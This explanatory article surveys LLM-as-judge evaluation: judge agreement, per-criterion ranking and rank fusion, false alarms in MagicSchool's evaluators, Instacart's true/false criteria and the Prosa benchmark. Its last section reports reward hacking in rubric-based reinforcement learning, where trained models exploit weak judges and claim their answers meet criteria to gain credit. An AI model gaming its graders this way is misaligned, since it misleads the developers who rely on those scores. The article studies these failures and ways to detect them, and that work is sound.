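The same approach could work for the shop's support bots. A judge would rank the bots' replies to each customer, then check whether each reply addresses the fault, mentions the free repair and gives every step needed to arrange it. The rankings would separate similar replies, and the checks would show whether any of them told the customer what to do.

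### Why judges can disagree on labels but agree on rankings

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots act on needs that users imply but don't state. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 each labelled the same 1,109 replies from seven models as pass, partial or fail.

| Judges | Kappa on labels | Rank correlation of the models | 95% interval for the rank correlation |
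|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Claude | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.32 to 1.00 |
| Claude and Kimi | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.39 to 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 and Kimi | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.14 to 0.96 |

The judges agreed only moderately on individual replies but more closely on the order of the models. Averaging over many replies can produce this pattern. Suppose one model truly passes 60% of the time and another 50%, and two judges each get a random 20% of the labels wrong. The judges agree on 68% of the labels, for a kappa of about 0.36. Their errors shrink the expected gap between the models from ten points to six but don't reverse it. Each judge ranks the better model first about 91% of the time with 160 replies per model, and more than 99% of the time with 640.

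The calculation assumes random errors that affect all models alike, but a judge may favour one model. GPT-5.5 came first overall when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first with both of the other judges. On replies after the user's task was finished, GPT-5.5 led by 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as judge, 8.2 with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi. These results are consistent with judges preferring models from their own family, although GPT-5.5 led on these replies with all three judges.

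The benefit of averaging also depends on how far apart the models are. For needs that users implied early in a conversation, GPT-5.4 and Claude had a kappa of 0.43 but a rank correlation of only 0.14. For replies after the task was finished, kappa was lower (0.37), but the rank correlation was 0.96. With only seven models, both correlations are very uncertain.

Larger evaluations can give much steadier rankings. Malaquias Junior and colleagues found that, with 1,000 conversations, three judges using the filtered checklists ranked 16 systems in exactly the same order. The filtered checklists also widened the average gap between neighbouring systems. Splitting the judgment without filtering did not widen the gap, which was 2.24 points with holistic scores and 2.22 with unfiltered checklists.

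### Separate criteria and rank fusion together

None of the experiments above ranks outputs separately on each criterion and then fuses the rankings. *CriterAlign* (2026) comes closer. It tests a judge that predicts which of two pieces of code people prefer. A single overall comparison was right 60.4% of the time. Scoring each piece alone on separate criteria was less accurate, at 47.5% to 55.0% depending on the method. Comparing the two pieces on each criterion raised accuracy to 61.8%. Comparing the pieces directly mattered much more than splitting the judgment into criteria, which gained only 1.4 points over the single comparison. With only two candidates, there is also no ranking of three or more outputs to fuse.

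*Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) describes a competition in which one team fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model for each quality of a report and combined the results. Other teams averaged scores on separate criteria, and one of them identified ties as a major source of error for holistic judges. The teams used different judges, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the combining rule.

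The most direct test is in *RARE* (2026), where GPT-5 nano ranked sentences on five criteria. *RARE* combined the results either by averaging the model's confidence scores or by reciprocal rank fusion. The table shows the quality of the top three sentences, where 1 is the best possible value.

| Prompt | Average of scores | Reciprocal rank fusion |
|---|---|---|
| One call for overall quality | 0.352 | – |
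| One call listing all five criteria | 0.325 | 0.419 |
| Five calls, one per criterion | 0.376 | 0.463 |

Both methods in each row use the same number of calls, so the comparison is fair. Rank fusion gained about 0.09 with either prompt, while separate calls gained 0.04 to 0.05. Mismatched scales explain little of the benefit, because rescaling each criterion's scores to a 0 to 1 range before averaging them over the five calls raised the result only from 0.376 to 0.391.

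This test uses rank fusion with the constant k set to 0, so first place is worth twice as much as second. A sentence that comes first on one criterion can therefore do well despite poor ranks on the others. This may suit a measure that counts only the top three, and other fusion rules might gain less.

*RARE* gives evidence that rank fusion works better than averaging for one small model on one sentence-ranking task. It doesn't settle how scoring separate criteria compares with giving a single overall score, because the overall prompt used one call and the separate criteria used five. A fair test would average five overall scores, fuse five separate rankings, and compare both results with human judgments of complete answers. No study described here does all of this.

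## Evidence from evaluators in use

Companies that run LLM judges every day have published some of what they learned. Their reports can show what a method costs, how it fails and whether it is feasible at scale. They rarely show how well the rejected method would have worked, because a team with a good enough method has little reason to test the alternative properly.

### When most alarms are false

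MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools and checks their output with 21 LLM evaluators. Each looks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or a mishandled crisis, and returns a pass or a fail. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how false alarms came to make up most of the queue that analysts review. In six months the evaluators made 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures. A second LLM judge re-examined those failures and disagreed with 94% of them. In one case, a vendor's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product hadn't got worse.

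The second judge may have been too lenient, but false alarms are to be expected when failures are rare. Let π be the share of replies that contain a failure, s the share of those that the judge flags, and f the share of sound replies that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a failure, and the judge catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of sound replies. In 100,000 replies, it catches 95 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags 999 sound replies. Only 8.7% of its flags are correct, even though it classifies about 99% of replies correctly. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall below one in 1,000.

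### What MagicSchool changed

The team made three changes. It set a limit of three to five runs per response for most evaluators and raised an alarm only if every run returned a fail. The runs stop as soon as one returns a pass, so most responses need only about one call. The team also chose a judge model for each evaluator and edited most rubrics so that only clear, serious failures count.

Rohlfs and colleagues tested the result on two sets of invented cases. One had 2,482 difficult requests with ordinary answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other had 570 responses with obvious, serious failures planted in them, between 12 and 79 per evaluator.

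| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 ordinary answers | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Planted failures caught by the worst evaluator | 73.3% | 100% |

Two evaluators had produced 61% of the original flags. One flagged 55% of the cases for shallow answers, and the other flagged 44% for signs of AI-style writing. Much of the improvement therefore came from these two criteria, for which almost any standard is arguable.

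The rise in confirmed failures may partly reflect a change in the audit, since people checked all 88 later flags by hand, while fixed rules dismissed some of the earlier 4,002. This hardly affects the conclusion, because even if the earlier flags had included 43 real failures, precision would have been only 1.1%. The paper also describes 20 of the later flags, raised for incomplete answers, as false alarms in one place and real failures in another. The totals add up only if most were false alarms, because malformed answers, truncated answers and mathematical errors already account for about 35 of the 43 confirmed failures.

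A more serious limitation is that the team adjusted the evaluators using the same 2,482 cases, so precision on new cases could well be lower. The paper doesn't report precision on real traffic.

Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test the three changes separately, but their records suggest that the rubric edits were the main cause of the improvement. Requiring three runs to agree, without changing the rubric, cut flags by about 40% for three evaluators. If the false alarms had been random, nearly all of them would have disappeared, so the judge was mostly repeating the same mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends discounting agreement between judges whose outputs are highly correlated, which applies strongly to repeated runs of one model. Five of the final evaluators run only once, including the one for reading level, whose flag rate fell from 11.3%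 to zero.

The most common edit, made to 11 of the 21 rubrics, was an instruction to consider the response as a whole instead of failing it for any one item on a list. For example, the rubric for excessive praise had four triggers, including three or more phrases of praise close together, and it failed warm feedback that also corrected the student's work. Under the new rubric, a response fails only if the praise is also unambiguous and dominates it.

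This is evidence against letting any single item fail a response, which compounds the judge's mistakes as a veto does, but not against averaging the items. MagicSchool also kept a separate evaluator for each kind of failure. Five broader evaluators, which checked responses against long and varied sets of instructions, still flagged 2% to 21% of cases after the changes. The team now thinks it would do better to write a specific evaluator for each of the most important instructions.

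### What unanimity trades away

The table shows how likely each voting rule is to flag a response, given how often a single run would flag it.

| Single run | Majority of three | All of three | All of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 86% | 77% |
| 70% | 78% | 34% | 17% |
| 30% | 22% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.01% | below 0.001% |

Counting a failure only when every run flags it removes occasional false alarms, but it also discards real failures that the judge flags on most, but not all, runs. It doesn't remove mistakes that the judge makes on every run.

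MagicSchool's planted failures can't show how many real failures the unanimity rule misses, because the team kept only unambiguous cases on which several LLM judges had also agreed. The smallest set had only 12 failures, so catching all of them is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The evaluators caught more planted failures than before, but not because of unanimity, since extra runs can only turn a fail into a pass. The improvement must have come from the new judge models or the rubric edits, which made nine rubrics stricter about the most important failures.

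The trade-off may still suit MagicSchool, because the evaluators feed a review queue, a separate system moderates conversations as they happen, and the team records split verdicts at a lower priority.

Learning Commons, which also provides evaluators for education, suggests a different rule, taking the majority of three runs. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports on judges that caught fewer than a quarter of wrong outputs. A minority vote suits judges that miss so many failures. Flagging an output when at least 4 of 14 judges objected reduced the largest error to 2.8%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote. Requiring unanimity is better suited to a judge that raises too many false alarms.

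### Instacart's true/false criteria

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, has a task much like the kettle shop's. Its evaluation system checks whole customer support chats against true/false criteria and adds up the results. In the company's 2025 post *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation*, Wu says that true/false answers were more consistent than a 1–10 scale, agreed better with people and needed less work on the prompts. Wu gives no figures for this comparison, including the number of chats.

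The judge's accuracy was nearly perfect on professional tone and above 90% on whether the bot understood the context. In one example, a customer writes that the shopper said the customer's card was declined, and mentions paying with a digital wallet. Judging this case correctly requires the information that Instacart's shoppers pay with a company card, which makes the digital wallet irrelevant. Conciseness was the hardest criterion, partly because LLM judges were often stricter about it than people were. The team now uses the conciseness score only to notice large changes.

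These accuracy figures come from a more elaborate method than asking a single question. One model criticises the chat as a customer would, another defends the bot, and a third decides. The figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of chats met each criterion. If 90% of chats meet a criterion, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate. The team compared the judge with human raters and revised the criteria until the two agreed well, but Wu doesn't mention a final test on new chats.

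Wu also reports that one fault could lead the judge to mark several related criteria as failed, so the team looks for the main problem and reads the judge's explanations. The separate criteria seem to have helped with diagnosis. In one chat, they showed that the bot had lost track of the conversation and repeated itself, and the team then fixed the problem.

### How Prosa filtered its criteria

*Prosa*, the Portuguese chat benchmark from May 2026, provides the numbers that Instacart's post lacks. Malaquias Junior and colleagues compared holistic scores with pass/fail criteria, using the same judges and conversations, and applied five filters to the criteria:

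1. Remove a criterion if all 16 systems pass it.
2. Remove it if all 16 fail it.
3. Remove it if the two best systems fail it and the worst one passes.
4. Remove it if a verdict changes across three identical runs.
5. Drop any conversation that has no criteria left.

Filtering left 8,408 criteria for 981 conversations. Under holistic scoring, the two judges that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 systems the same rank. They agreed on 14 ranks with the unfiltered criteria and on all 16 with the filtered ones. Most of the improvement therefore came before filtering, which only resolved one swap between two systems.

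Filtering also widened the average gap between neighbouring systems by 47%, which Malaquias Junior and colleagues present as a gain in discriminative power. But the score is the share of criteria passed, so removing criteria that every system passes or fails automatically widens the gaps. If all the discarded criteria had been of this kind, the gaps would have grown by 54%. The wider gaps don't show that the filtered benchmark distinguishes systems better. The third filter is also somewhat circular, because it removes evidence against the existing ranking.

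Gemini 3 Flash produces the same ranking as GPT-4.1, but evaluating a new system with it costs about $2.10 instead of about $7.

These results all concern stability between judges, and Malaquias Junior and colleagues haven't yet compared the rankings with human judgments. That comparison matters because GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after seeing three sample answers, one of them its own, and then came first in the ranking. It may be the best system, but if the criteria favour it, agreement between the judges won't reveal this, because they all use the same criteria.

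Putting all the criteria in one call may also have affected the verdicts. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges are more lenient about a rule when it is part of a larger set. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a reply about giving melatonin to a 10-year-old for breaking a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violations when it checked the full set. *Prosa* requires a verdict on every criterion, which may reduce this leniency. The ranking would not change if the leniency raised all the systems' scores equally.

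### Google's advice on auditing judges

In October 2026 Google published guidance that recommends separate criteria. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, the guidance has three parts:

- Repeat the evaluation of the same output. Large swings in the score suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
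- Use several judges. Give each one a single criterion, to limit the halo effect, and have at least two different models assess the same output.

Lagonsin reports that Google supports this with published research on judges' biases, but mentions no test of the three steps themselves. The advice about chance agreement matters most when failures are rare. Consensus between models is a weaker safeguard, because different models often make the same mistakes.

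Google's *Build an expert judge*, a Chrome for Developers guide, recommends 30 labels from an expert over 300 from non-experts. Thirty careful labels can expose a badly worded criterion, but they measure the judge's accuracy only roughly. If the judge matches 27 of them, its true rate of agreement could be from about 73% to 98%. If one reply in 1,000 contains a serious failure, 30 random replies will almost certainly contain none, so a developer would need to plant some failures, as MagicSchool did.

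### Training against the checklist

Once developers have a score, they try to raise it. A mild way to do this is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose checklist scores and true quality are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7. The best-scoring of 16 answers will be about 1.8 standard deviations above average on the checklist, but only about 1.2 above average in quality.

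In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a judge scores them against a checklist, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model can learn to write answers whose checklist scores measure quality much less accurately.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. In some runs the reward came from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and in others from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, assessed the answers.

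With the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. On medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria that this judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, and that share rose to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes were accepting half of a two-part criterion and crediting a claim that the answer only implied. In the kettle example, a judge might mark "says that the repair is free and explains how to arrange it" as met for a reply that only says the repair is free.

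The stronger judge didn't prevent a second problem. After the model was trained on medical questions, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when using the checklist. Without the checklist, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The table shows how the panel's ratings without the checklist changed, on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
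|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The checklists probably encouraged this. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, and 8.6% to criteria that require avoiding something or checking that a claim is true. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

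The researchers trained only one model per setup and had LLMs, not people, rate quality. If these judges are too strict about brevity, as Instacart's were, their ratings may exaggerate the fall in conciseness, but that wouldn't explain the fall in factual correctness.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in medicine and suggests that the effect depends on the subject. Two judges compared a model's answers from before and after training without seeing a checklist. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

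| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Both judges rated the model's writing as better after training on a checklist. In science they disagreed almost completely, so a holistic comparison isn't a neutral measure of quality either. Human ratings would be more convincing, but neither study collected them for these comparisons.

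Developers can check during training whether a model is exploiting its judge's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the two judges' scores reveals this exploitation, but it can't reveal a missing criterion if both judges use the same list.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that learned to gain credit by claiming that their answers were correct or met the criteria. Late in one training run, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of the prompts, so the checklist could no longer distinguish between the answers to those prompts.

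The total can also hide a decline in one quality. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that scores on some qualities fell as the total rose, because training favoured the qualities with the most criteria. Their remedy compares answers with one another on each quality separately, then combines the results, much as rank fusion does. They report more stable improvements in chat, science and medicine.
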